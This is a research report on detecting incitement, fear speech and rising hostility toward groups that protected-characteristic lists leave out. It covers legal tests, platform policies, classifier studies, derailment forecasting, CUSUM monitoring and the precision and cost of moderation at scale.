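| How does the message spread, and how far? | Extent and magnitude | Medium | Network data, and local knowledge of people's other sources |
| Does the speaker mean to incite? | Intent | Not required | The post, the account's earlier posts and human judgement |
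| Is the audience ready to act on it? | Part of likelihood | Audience | Network data on who saw it, and local knowledge of their fears |
| What is the history and present situation? | Context | Context | Local knowledge |
| How likely is violence, and how soon? | Likelihood | The overall judgement | All of the above |

The clearest difference between legal incitement and speech that can lead to violence is intent. Media Defence's *Module 6* explains that the Rabat test's intent requirement calls for advocacy and incitement, so merely circulating a message is not enough. But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) points out that a false rumour of a coming attack can make violence look like self-defence, even if nobody intended that. A frightened man who forwards the rumour to his neighbours would not meet the intent requirement, but his message could still get people killed.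 A platform trying to prevent violence has more reason to consider a message's likely effect than a court deciding whether to imprison him.

The Rabat plan also keeps the treaty's closed list, so its test, as written, doesn't apply to incitement against a political party, a profession or drug users. But none of the six questions depends on the kind of group, so a platform could ask them about a threat to nurses as easily as about a threat to Muslims.

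A classifier that reads one post at a time cannot answer most of the questions, but account and network data help with some of them. ARTICLE 19's *Prohibiting incitement to hatred*, a policy paper from a free-expression group, divides extent into how public the expression is, how it is spread and its magnitude. A platform could measure much of this by counting views and shares. Follower counts are a poor measure of a speaker's influence, because a village elder with 200 followers may have more power to start a riot than a comedian with two million.

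The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* breaks the six criteria into smaller ones, with advice on how to evaluate each. A platform could put these in a policy prompt as questions. A language model would then probably answer all of them, including whether violence is likely this week in a district about which it has no recent information. The prompt would need to let the model answer "unknown" and pass the post to someone who knows the district.

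The Dangerous Speech Project observes that speech just before an outbreak of violence tends to be explicit, while speech months or years earlier is often coded and ambiguous. A detector of explicit calls to violence will therefore work best just before violence breaks out, when there is the least time to act on its results.

### Threats under Meta's rules

Rules against threats already cover unlisted groups, but not always as fully as listed ones. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy divides threats by how badly they could hurt someone.

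| Possible result of the violence | Group with a protected characteristic | Any other group, such as artists |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Remove | Remove |
| Serious injury | Remove | Remove if credible |
| Less than serious injury | Remove | No general protection |

The policy counts hopes and conditional statements as threats, along with plans and calls to action, so "I hope someone shoots the landlords" breaks it. The policy also has its own list of protected groups, made up of two occupations. Meta removes threats against police officers and election officials whether or not the threats are credible.

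Meta exempts some threats because of their target. It treats "Terrorists deserve to be killed" and similar statements about "other violent actors" as non-credible unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. This exception prevents many pointless removals, but campaigns against a group often begin by calling its members violent criminals. To apply the rule to a post about killing drug dealers, a model would have to distinguish people who are violent from people the writer has only called violent.

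Meta's moderators need two signs to treat a coded statement as a veiled threat. One is in the statement itself, such as the reference to historical violence in "Landlords should remember what happened to the kulaks". The other comes from the context, such as a warning from local experts that violence could be imminent, or a report from the target or an authorised representative. It isn't obvious who could report on behalf of all landlords.

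The violence policy doesn't cover "Artists are parasites" or "Drug users are vermin", because neither contains a threat. It does prohibit "Exterminate the vermin", posted about drug users, because that is a call to kill. The invented post about landlords hiring thugs is a worse gap. The violence policy doesn't apply because the writer threatens nobody. Meta's separate rule against alleging violent crime might cover the post if it were about a religious group, but landlords aren't on its list of protected groups. Neither policy clearly prohibits the post, although the Dangerous Speech framework treats this kind of accusation as one of the strongest justifications for violence.

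### Fear speech in India and on Gab

Researchers call posts like that fear speech. The legal scholar Antoine Buyse defined it in 2014 as expression aimed at instilling existential fear of an ethnic or religious group. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), Saha, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected their messages for a year. They chose messages containing words related to Muslims, and three annotators read each one. Of the 4,782 different messages, 1,142 were fear speech. Many of these described past attacks or warned that Muslims would take over the country.

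Existing tools for detecting hate did little better on these messages than labelling every message harmless, which would have given a macro F1 of a little over 0.4. A hate speech model scored 0.49 and a dictionary of Indian hate terms 0.53. Perspective gave fear speech an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hate speech about Muslims from another dataset. Fear speech usually contains no insults, so a model that relies on insults has little to detect.

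Training on fear speech helped, but not enough for practical use. The best model, based on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa, reached a macro F1 of 0.71. Its precision on fear speech was 0.51, so about half its flags were wrong. Saha and colleagues decided against using its output for further analysis.

Fear speech messages averaged 500 words, but the model could process only 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Giving it the first 128 and last 128 tokens produced better results than giving it the first 256, possibly because some messages appeal to the reader only at the end. A moderation system that cuts off the ends of long posts could miss these appeals.

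The researchers examined 200 of the model's errors with a tool that estimates which words influenced a decision. In some, the model had responded to mentions of Muslims without detecting the fear, a reliance on the target also seen in the earlier experiments on hate. Every message in the dataset contained a word related to Muslims, so the test can't show whether the model would recognise the same warning about landlords.

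Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023) covered more targets in a larger study, *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*. They labelled about 10,000 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated American social network. About 1,800 were fear speech and 4,000 were hate speech, and a post could be both. The average toxicity score from Perspective was 0.69 for hate speech, 0.51 for fear speech and 0.47 for normal posts. Because the averages for fear speech and normal posts are so close, any toxicity threshold low enough to catch most of the fear speech would probably also flag a large share of the normal posts.

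A BERT-based model trained on the Gab labels had a macro F1 of 0.63. The researchers then kept only the fear speech labels with model confidence above 0.7, manually checked a small sample, and found more than 70% of them correct. That is accurate enough to study fear speech across a network, but if posts were deleted on that basis, up to three in every ten deleted posts would be harmless.

People also disagree about what counts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.36 in the Indian study and 0.30 in the Gab study. Both studies used small language models. Current ones would probably do better, but no model can reliably match labels that annotators don't agree on.

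Both studies also define fear speech by the target's identity. The Indian study restricts it to ethnic or religious groups, and the Gab study adds attributes such as sexual orientation, disability and gender. Removing these restrictions would extend the definition to speech about landlords, but also to many legitimate warnings, some of them true. For example, "Oil companies will make the planet unlivable" instils existential fear of a group, and so does a union leaflet about an employer's plans. A detector for fear speech about any group would therefore need to narrow its definition in another way, such as requiring the post to present violence as the answer.

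### A competition on violence-inciting text

*BLP-2023 Task 1* (Saha, Junaed and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by labelling the kind of violence. The competition used 6,046 Bangla YouTube comments about violent events in Bangladesh and West Bengal, each with one of three labels. Direct violence meant explicit threats against people or communities, such as killing, rape, vandalism, deportation or forced conversion. Passive violence meant abuse or any justification of violence, and everything else was non-violence.

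These definitions include no protected characteristics, so "Burn down the artists' studios" would be direct violence and "Artists are parasites" would be passive violence. The drawback is that passive violence, the middle category, is very broad. One of the organisers' examples of it reads, in machine translation, "Blame the government, stop the government brokering", which most people would call a political complaint.

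Twenty-seven teams entered. The winner, DeepBlueAI, had a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the organisers' best baseline. DeepBlueAI's results for each label were as follows.

| Label | Test comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violence | 201 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Passive violence | 719 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Non-violence | 1,096 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

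The winning system found 171 of the 201 direct threats, but it also gave that label to 130 other comments. On average, the teams' systems wrongly labelled about 97 passive comments and 61 non-violent ones as direct violence, so most of these false alarms were abuse or approval of violence. The most common mistake overall was labelling passive comments as non-violent, which happened to about a third of them. A platform that wants to remove threats but leave insults up can tolerate that mistake more easily than false alarms about threats.

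Precision would be lower on most real platforms, where threats are rarer than in this test. If one comment in a hundred were a direct threat and the error rates stayed the same, the winner's precision on that label would fall from 0.57 to about 0.11.

All 27 teams misclassified the same 72 comments. One was a warning that translates as "See you in the field if you say something bad about Qur'an". It names no act of violence, so a reader has to know what people usually mean by such an invitation.

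### Newer data and the question of transfer

People may find it easier to agree on explicit threats than on fear. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), three annotators coded 30,000 posts from sources that included Parler and a forum for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. They disagreed about only 676 posts, or roughly 2%. This figure can overstate agreement about violent posts, because it's easy to agree that an ordinary post contains no violence. If 1,500 of the posts were violent and all the disagreements were about those, the annotators would have disagreed about 45% of them. The disagreements were about implied threats, satire, how likely a threat was to be carried out, and hypothetical statements such as "If X happens, then people should Y".

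Developers looking for training data also need to check what a label means. The Latent Hate dataset has an incitement label, but the definition used in *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on training models to explain their decisions, covers flaunting a group's unity and power or praising hate groups. A model trained on this label would learn to flag a boast about white power but not a call to burn landlords' houses.

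Other datasets separate kinds of incitement by target or aim. The *Politically Aggressive Bengali Dataset* has labels for inciting assassination, communal violence and rebellion, so it includes political violence that datasets about religious or ethnic groups may leave out. *BanDANGA*, with 12,720 Bengali texts, covers only communal and sectarian violence.

The fear speech studies and the competition all drew their test posts from the same collections as their training posts, and none trained a model on some targets and tested it on others. The best evidence that threat detection transfers to unlisted groups is still the Turkish experiment on politics and sports by Toraman and colleagues, whose hate label covered threats and incitement. The counterevidence comes from Fasching and Lelkes, who attached a call to action to most of their test sentences and still found that average scores differed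 a good deal between groups.

The data for a proper test of transfer to unlisted groups may already exist. *Mapping Violence* (Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives 13,000 Bangla texts two independent labels. The first is the type of violence (religious, ethnic, otherwise communal or non-communal). The second is how the writer expresses it (derogation, antipathy, prejudice or repression, which includes threats of harm). A researcher could train a model on threats against religious communities and test it on non-communal threats, with both labelled under the same rules. She would first have to remove threats against individuals from the non-communal texts.

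### One threat against three groups

The differences between the rules are clearest when only the target of a threat changes. For example, the invented post "They are planning to attack us. Break their legs first" could be about Roma people, members of a Green party or journalists.

| Rule | Roma people | Green party members | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabat test | A crime if all six parts are met | Not covered | Not covered |
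| Dangerous Speech framework | Depends on audience and context | Depends on audience and context | Depends on audience and context |
| Meta's violence policy | Remove | Remove if credible | Remove if credible |
| Fear speech, Indian study | Yes | No | No |
| Fear speech, Gab study | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bangla competition | Direct violence | Direct violence | Direct violence |

OpenAI's moderation model should flag all three, with the first under hate/threatening and the others under harassment/threatening.

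Only the framework and the competition's labels treat the three targets alike. The competition's annotators could label the post from its words alone, but applying the framework also requires knowing the context. Under the framework, the post might be very dangerous if it targets journalists in a country where mobs have attacked reporters, and hardly dangerous if it targets the Greens in a quiet town.

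The result under Meta's policy depends on the verb. If the post urged people to kill, Meta would remove all three versions. If it urged them to slap someone, which presumably falls short of serious injury, the general rule would protect only Roma people. The list of protected characteristics therefore matters most for milder threats.

The credibility condition makes sense because people say they'd like to break a politician's legs far more often than they mean it. But it makes the rule harder to automate for unlisted groups. A classifier that reads only the post can apply Meta's rule to the version about Roma people. For the other two, someone has to work out whether the threat is credible, which may depend on who wrote it, who is reading it and what has been happening nearby.

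## Detecting rising hostility over time

Whether a threat against journalists is credible may depend on what people posted before it. Earlier posts can also show an escalation that no single post contains. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) describe two Wikipedia editors arguing about how long a Belgian political crisis lasted. One keeps asking for sources and the other answers dismissively. No comment is openly offensive, but a reader can sense the tension, and the argument ends in a personal attack.

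Hostility within a conversation usually escalates over hours or days and ends with one participant insulting another. Hostility across a population builds over weeks or months and targets a group, so detecting it requires a different method. If forty people in a thread calmly agree that landlords are parasites, a program that forecasts quarrels would not flag the thread, because nobody is quarrelling, but a count of hostile posts about landlords would rise by forty.

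### Forecasting personal attacks

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task of predicting whether a conversation that starts politely will end in a personal attack. The researchers paired each Wikipedia conversation that ended in an attack with one from the same discussion page that stayed civil, so that a model couldn't simply learn which topics cause fights. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in the opening exchanges of the conversations that ended in an attack.

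Their method used only the first two comments. CRAFT, the model in *Trouble on the Horizon*, makes a new forecast after every comment. One network turns each comment into a vector, a second combines the vectors in order, and the model outputs the probability of an attack. It raises an alert if

P(attack | comments 1 to k) > T

where k is the number of comments so far and T is a fixed threshold.

Half of the 4,188 Wikipedia conversations in the new dataset ended in an attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CRAFT was right in 66.5% of cases, compared with about 59% for the earlier method, but it raised a false alarm in 44% of the civil conversations. Its alerts came three comments before the attack on average, and more than half came at least three hours before it.

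The order of the comments made some difference. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments before an alert, CRAFT no longer predicted derailment in about a fifth of cases. But a version trained and tested on shuffled conversations was still 65% accurate, so most of the signal was in what people wrote. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, changed the training to get earlier warnings. This lowered F1 slightly on carefully labelled data and made performance much worse on noisier data.

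Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. A conversation counted as derailed if moderators removed its last comment for being rude or hostile to another user. Google's language model Gemma 2 was the most accurate. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, reduced Gemma 2's false alarms by teaching it when to wait. In the table, CRAFT's figures come from Tran and colleagues, and the others come from Kim and colleagues.

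| Forecaster | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | False-positive rate | Comments of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 with waiting | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 3.8 |

The idea of waiting came from watching people do the task. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alert. In their second round they were about 70% accurate, like the model, but they raised false alarms in only 16% of civil conversations and seemed to sense when an argument was about to cool down. They also missed 44% of the attacks.

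Kim and colleagues imitated this with simulated replies. When Gemma 2's estimate passes the threshold, the system writes ten possible next comments and makes a new forecast for each. If at least eight of the ten bring the estimate back down, the system waits for the real next comment. The estimate then fell in 83.5% of these cases. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) also generates continuations, but bases its forecast on them. When Kim and colleagues tried a similar method, averaging the forecasts over the simulated replies, false alarms rose slightly, to 36.2%.

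Even the improved system's alerts would be mostly false on an ordinary forum, because far fewer conversations derail there than in the test data, where half did. If 50 of 1,000 conversations ended in an attack, the system would forecast 34 of them and raise about 254 false alarms, so about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, report a much higher score, an F1 of 0.90, on discussions between programmers on GitHub, and 0.80 on a separate collection. Their system prompts a language model to summarise how the conversation is going, then to estimate the risk of toxicity from the summary. But it makes only one forecast, from everything written before the first toxic comment, so it does not have to determine when to raise an alert. Imran and colleagues had also removed 34 threads in which the toxicity came without warning.

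None of these forecasters needs a list of protected groups, because they predict attacks on anyone taking part in the conversation. An artist in an argument gets the same protection as any other participant, but this protection doesn't extend to artists who are not in the conversation.

### Finding a target that nobody listed

A system that monitors hostility toward a fixed list of groups will detect a campaign against librarians only if someone put librarians on the list beforehand. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) makes this objection to detectors with a closed set of target labels.

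*Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) used no list of groups. It searched for posts containing "I", an optional word such as "really", a verb such as "hate", and then any target. This search would find "I really hate librarians" even if nobody had thought to look for hostility towards librarians. It also returns complaints such as "I hate owing people favours", and it misses "Librarians are parasites".

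A language model can handle more kinds of sentence. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025) prompts Llama 3.2 to judge whether a text is toxic and, if so, to identify which groups it mentions and which of those it attacks. If a text accuses one group of endangering another, the accused group counts as the target. For "Librarians are poisoning our children", the model should therefore label librarians as the target and children as bystanders. The prompt doesn't restrict which groups the model can name. For monitoring, though, the model would also have to extract groups from harmless posts, since a rise in hostility towards librarians is hard to interpret without knowing how much people normally talk about them.

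The next step is to score what each post says about the group. Signs of dehumanisation are one possible input, but a system that counted only those might react late. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, labelled 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US election for six kinds of hostile rhetoric. They then looked at when each kind first appeared in 2,513 narratives, which are sets of posts about the same claim or event. The kinds that tended to appear early were drawing a line between "us" and "them", insulting the group and calling for action against it. Dehumanisation and talk of threats tended to come later, and blaming the group for social problems came last. In narratives where dehumanisation and calls for action first appeared at different times, dehumanisation came first only 29%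 of the time.

Rare kinds of speech tend to show up later by chance, but the order of the six kinds held after the researchers adjusted for frequency. This order doesn't contradict the idea that dehumanisation prepares people for violence, because "action" here includes deporting people or banning them from something. The labels are imperfect, since they came from a language model with a precision of 0.70 on the test set. Still, a monitor for newly targeted groups should probably count insults and calls for exclusion as well as vermin metaphors.

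### A running total for librarians

The last step is to compare each group with its own past. A politician may get thousands of hostile posts in a normal week and a librarian almost none, so one threshold for everybody would either flag politicians constantly or never flag librarians. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each week exceeds the group's usual level:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

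Here x_t is the number of hostile posts in week t, μ is the group's usual weekly number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at 0 and can't fall below it. The system raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose librarians usually get 10 hostile posts a week, and the engineers choose k = 3 and h = 15. All the counts are invented.

| Week | Hostile posts | Calculation | S |
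|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 13 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 13 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 + 15 − 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 + 16 − 13 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 + 17 − 13 | 9 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 + 18 − 13 | 14 |
| 7 | 19 | 14 + 19 − 13 | 20 |

The alarm comes in week 7. A rule that required twice the usual number in a single week would not have triggered by then, because 19 is less than 20. With h = 8 the alarm would come in week 5, but ordinary variation would also cause more false alarms. These add up when a system watches every group that people mention. If it follows 5,000 groups and each produces one false alarm in 100 weeks, analysts will get 50 a week.

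The engineers also have to decide when to update μ. If they recalculate it every few weeks, a slow campaign becomes part of the baseline and the alarm stops while the abuse continues.

### False alarms and hidden campaigns

News can trigger the alarm without any change in attitude. Suppose people normally post 1,000 times a week about librarians, and 1% of the posts are hostile. If a library strike triples the number of posts and the hostile share stays at 1%, hostile posts rise from 10 to 30, S jumps from 0 to 17 and the alarm goes off. In *Changepoint Detection in Highly-Attributed Dynamic Graphs* (2024), a weekly chart of the network of people posting under #Iran signalled a change in the week of Mahsa Amini's death in September 2022. The change was real, but it reflected outrage at a death rather than hostility towards a group.

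Tracking the hostile share of mentions avoids the false alarm about the strike. *The Pulse of Mood Online* (2024) does this for emotions, and compares the level two weeks after a change with the average for the week before it, which helps to separate a brief surge from a lasting shift. But the share alone can hide harm, since librarians would receive three times as much abuse during the strike while the share stayed at 1%. Analysts therefore need to see both the share and the number of hostile mentions.

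A calendar of events isn't enough to explain away alerts about rising hostility. Lupu, Sear and colleagues (2023), in *Offline events and online hate*, studied seven types of hate on six platforms and found that protests and elections were often followed by rises in types that had little to do with the event. By contrast, *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) found that the weekly amount of hate in Singapore stayed steady through the main events of 2025.

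Coded names cause the opposite problem, a missed alarm. If librarians' attackers start calling them "cardigans", a program that extracts groups may classify the word as clothing. If 8 of the 19 hostile posts in week 7 use the nickname, the system counts only 11, S falls to 12, and the alarm doesn't go off. Word lists have the same weakness, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that they go out of date and can miss communities absent from the data used to build them.

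In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues look for new codes in posts that contain known antisemitic expressions. They pick out other expressions typical of those posts, count them, and keep the ones closest in meaning to known antisemitic terms. This works because antisemitism has a long recorded vocabulary to start from, whereas hostility to librarians has none, at least until the campaign is well under way. Hashtags might offer another starting point. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which examines three recent waves of hate, reports that attackers often react to events and can use related hashtags. A monitor that followed the hashtags about a library strike might find hostile posts that never name librarians.

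Small languages may have too little text for counts to show a trend. The Singapore study confirmed 403 hateful comments in Malay across all targets, or about eight a week over the year. A group that received 5% of them would get about two in five weeks. With so few comments, a cumulative sum can't distinguish a campaign from chance unless the campaign is very large.

Weak classifiers make this worse, because their errors can change over time. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, includes politics and occupation among its targets. Political targets, which many lists of protected groups leave out, appear in 76% of its hateful tweets. Without any training on the collection, GPT-5 found 66% of the hateful tweets from 2013 but only 50% of those from 2015. If the true amount of hate had been the same in both years, GPT-5 would have flagged about 18% fewer tweets in 2015, taking its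 precision into account, which would have looked like a decline in hate.

This problem also affects English. *Stronger Together* (2025) used a classifier to test whether hate was rising in New Zealand. The classifier was 89% accurate, but its macro F1 was 0.59 because it did badly on rare classes, including hate speech.

Coordinated accounts can fake a rise in hostility. One person with 20 accounts could raise the number of hostile posts about librarians from 10 to 30 and set off the alarm. Counting distinct accounts wouldn't catch this, but searching for near-identical texts might. Analysts shouldn't discard the coordinated posts they find, because an organised campaign may be more dangerous than a spontaneous one, even if fewer people believe in it. *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) points out that the Facebook propaganda that preceded and accompanied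 the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar was coordinated.

### Early-warning projects

Several organisations have built similar monitoring systems. *A Comprehensive Methodology for Monitoring Social Media*, by the UN's genocide prevention office (UNOSAPG), describes how to set one up, from choosing which forms of hate to monitor to training classifiers and sending alerts. It includes a design for an automated early-warning system and a case study from Costa Rica. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) ran a project called *Monitoring hate speech with data-driven alert system*, which cost about $155,000. It aimed to turn a classifier for English posts against displaced people into a web application that could alert staff almost in real time.

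*Monitoring Hate Speech in Indonesia* (2024) presents a public dashboard that led the country's election supervisory body to help monitor areas with a history of hate-related violence before regional elections. This is a success in adoption, but it is hard to find a published count, for any such project, of how many alerts were followed by violence and how many were not.

The UNHCR and Indonesian systems also monitor only groups that their builders chose in advance, so neither would detect a campaign against a group they left out, such as librarians. Broader monitoring is already needed. According to the Kroc Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Social Media, and Political Violence Prevention*, dehumanising posts about political opponents increased in Colombia around the 2022 elections and contributed to instability there.

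*Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (2025) comes closer to a general method. Its multilingual model is trained on posts from around the world to identify language that precedes collective violence, and its predictions were more accurate than those of traditional machine learning. The model learned partly to distinguish posts written before a conflict from those written after it. An early-warning office has the harder task of predicting which of many tense places will become violent.

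A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop Proceedings*, report that experts at an EU meeting on conflict prediction still saw problems with data access, funding and turning data into something usable. *Words That Hurt*, from the Norwegian research institute Vestlandsforsking, describes a system whose flags only prompt a human assessment and are not a reason to delete a post or ban its author. This seems right for a cumulative sum, which detects a change but not its cause.

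### Does online hostility predict violence?

An early-warning system is useful only if online hostility tends to come before violence. The most careful evidence is from India, where Schutte and colleagues collected posts from Koo, a now-defunct network popular with Hindu nationalists, and counted hashtags for "Jai Shri Ram" (Glory to Lord Ram). For many Indians the phrase is a peaceful expression of faith, but attackers have also used it as a battle cry. The researchers compared the hashtags' share of each day's activity with attacks on Muslims and Christians the next day, in ten states between September 2020 and February 2022. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for conditions that changed from week to week, such as COVID lockdowns.

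Greater use of the phrase was followed by more attacks the next day. An increase of one percentage point in its share corresponds to roughly 9% more attacks, according to the published estimates. Greater use of hashtags for Kabir, a saint associated with harmony between religions, was followed by fewer attacks.

The link disappeared during internet outages, which Schutte and colleagues take as a sign that the online speech itself had an effect. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The study covers only 99 attacks, so only a few can have happened during outages, and the link may have disappeared because there was too little data to detect it. Governments also imposed these shutdowns, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute where Schutte works, and may well have done so when they expected trouble and had more police on the streets.

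If the finding holds, it is a problem for every detector described so far. "Jai Shri Ram" attacks nobody, so neither a hate classifier, a dehumanisation detector nor a threat detector would flag it. A system that tracked how often people used the phrase could detect the change, but the phrase is a prayer, so the system would also count people who were praying.

Other studies give weaker support. *From Tweets to Streets* found that in New York City between 2019 and 2022, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of negative tweets about Asian people was associated with 15% more anti-Asian hate crimes in the same month. It found no significant link one or two months later. Monthly figures can't show whether the tweets or the crimes came first, and people also tweet about crimes that have already happened.

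*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* pooled only two studies on violent behaviour, neither of them an experiment, and found a moderate association with exposure to hate (0.47 standard deviations). A review from the University of Oxford found limited evidence that online speech directly causes offline violence, particularly in Africa, and gave more weight to historical and economic factors. Hostile posts could still help predict violence without causing it. But if the same long-standing grievances produce both the posts and the attacks, monitoring the posts may add little to what local people already know.

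All of this evidence on particular targets concerns listed groups, partly because of how authorities record attacks. *From online hate speech to offline hate crime*, for example, compares posts with Spanish police records of hate crimes against migrants and LGBT people. A hate crime is usually an offence motivated by a protected characteristic, so police would record an assault on a landlord for being a landlord as an ordinary assault. Crime statistics therefore reflect the same list as the classifiers. Testing whether hostility predicts violence against an unlisted group would require records sorted by the victim's job or party. Press freedom organisations keep such records for journalists, so journalists are a sensible group to start with.

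## Running category-free detection on a live platform

In many of the tests described so far, a third or more of the posts were abusive. On a live platform, perhaps one post in several thousand is abusive, and a category-free method has to work at that rate and at a cost the platform is willing to pay.

### The arithmetic of rare posts

Suppose users write 100 million posts a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule against dehumanising people, which makes 10,000 violating posts. A filter with a recall of 80% flags 8,000 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 500,000 of the 99.99 million harmless posts. In general,

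precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence (the share of posts that break the rule), r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Here precision is about 1.6%, so roughly 62 of every 63 flags are wrong.

A second model can check the flagged posts. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 7,200 correct flags and about 25,000 wrong ones remain. Precision rises to 22%, and recall falls from 80% to 72%.

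This improvement depends on the second model making different mistakes from the filter. Both may wrongly flag posts for the same reasons, such as a quoted insult or a group's name. If the second model kept 20% of the wrong flags instead of 5%, precision would be under 7%. The example also assumes that error rates stay the same from day to day, and it counts all posts equally, although a post does more harm if a million people see it than if nobody does.

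Dropping the list of protected groups makes violations more common, because dehumanising posts about groups such as artists and landlords now count too. In the last two rows of the table, the prevalence is 3 in 10,000.

| Rule | Correct flags after both models | Wrong flags after both models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a list | 7,200 | 25,000 | 22% |
| Without a list, same error rates | 21,600 | 25,000 | 46% |
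| Without a list, filter's false-positive rate doubled | 21,600 | 50,000 | 30% |

If error rates stay the same, the broader definition more than doubles precision, because there are more violations to find and almost as many harmless posts as before. But it also covers harder cases, such as angry posts about landlords or politicians, so the false-positive rate will probably rise. If that rate doubles, precision is still higher than with the list, so engineers who track only precision would think the system had improved even though it wrongly flags about twice as many harmless posts.

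Building a separate detector for each unlisted group would be much worse. If 1,000 of the day's posts dehumanise librarians, a detector for librarians with the same error rates would flag 720 of them correctly and 25,000 other posts wrongly, a precision of 2.8%. Each additional group's detector would add more wrong flags.

### Cost and delay

Real platforms can receive far more than 100 million posts a day. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months. That is at least 2 billion a day, of which the filter in the example would wrongly flag more than 10 million.

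Current models differ more in speed than in how much they catch. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared systems that check the text going into and coming out of chatbots. On incoming text, the specialised moderation model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful content in under 250 milliseconds. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% but took 724 milliseconds, though a better-optimised server might narrow the gap. Their false-positive rates were low, at below 1% and 0.3%, but even a 0.3% rate would produce 300,000 false positives across 100 million harmless posts.

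At 100 million posts a day, about 1,160 arrive each second. A model that takes 724 milliseconds per post would have to process around 840 at once, and more at busy times. If a lightweight filter passes on only the 508,000 posts it flags each day, the slower model receives about six a second and processes about four at once. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes this design for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. A light model discards low-risk videos, and a large model that interprets both images and text examines the rest.

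The filter also saves money. If the policy prompt and the post together come to 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $0.10, checking every post with the language model would cost $10,000 a day. Checking only the posts the filter flags would cost about $50. If moderators earn $20 an hour and spend a minute on each of the 32,000 posts that both models flag, their work would cost about $10,700 a day. These prices are assumptions, but with a filter in place, moderators' time is likely to be the largest expense, and most of it is spent on false flags.

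Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a platform has to check posts either before they appear, which leaves time only for a fast, less accurate model, or afterwards, when people may already have read them. A platform with two models can do some of both by running the filter as the user posts and the language model a few seconds later. They also note that moderation brings in no direct revenue, so companies are always under pressure to spend less on it.

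### A workable arrangement

A platform could combine these parts as follows:

1. Policy writers define dehumanising speech without a list of groups, and add exceptions for quotation and for criticism of what a group does.
2. A cheap filter scores every post. Engineers set its threshold low, because nothing later in the system will check a post that it lets through.
3. A language model reads each flagged post with the policy in its prompt. It answers separately whether the post presents people as less than human, who they are, whether the writer endorses the comparison and whether the post calls for harm.
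4. Moderators review the posts that are most severe or spreading fastest, and any that the model could not decide.
5. The platform removes calls for violence and uses milder responses for most other posts.
6. Authors and people who report posts can appeal, and analysts check samples of posts that the system left alone.

The filter is the stage most likely to miss attacks on unlisted groups. Suppose it is an ordinary hate classifier that catches 80% of attacks on listed groups and 10% of attacks on unlisted ones. The whole system then can't catch more than 10% of attacks on unlisted groups, however well the language model applies its policy. OpenAI's harassment score would be a better filter because it covers any target, though the company warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

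The language model will not follow the policy perfectly, as the tests of policy prompts showed. Learned exceptions like those Badhe and Tiwari developed could help without adding much delay, because the model applies them on its first pass over the post.

Human review can raise precision substantially. If moderators keep 95% of the correct flags and 3% of the wrong ones, 6,840 correct flags and 750 wrong ones remain, so precision is 90%. But reviewers also miss violations. In 2022 the Oversight Board ordered the removal of a cartoon that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 moderators had found no violation, although Serbs are a listed target.

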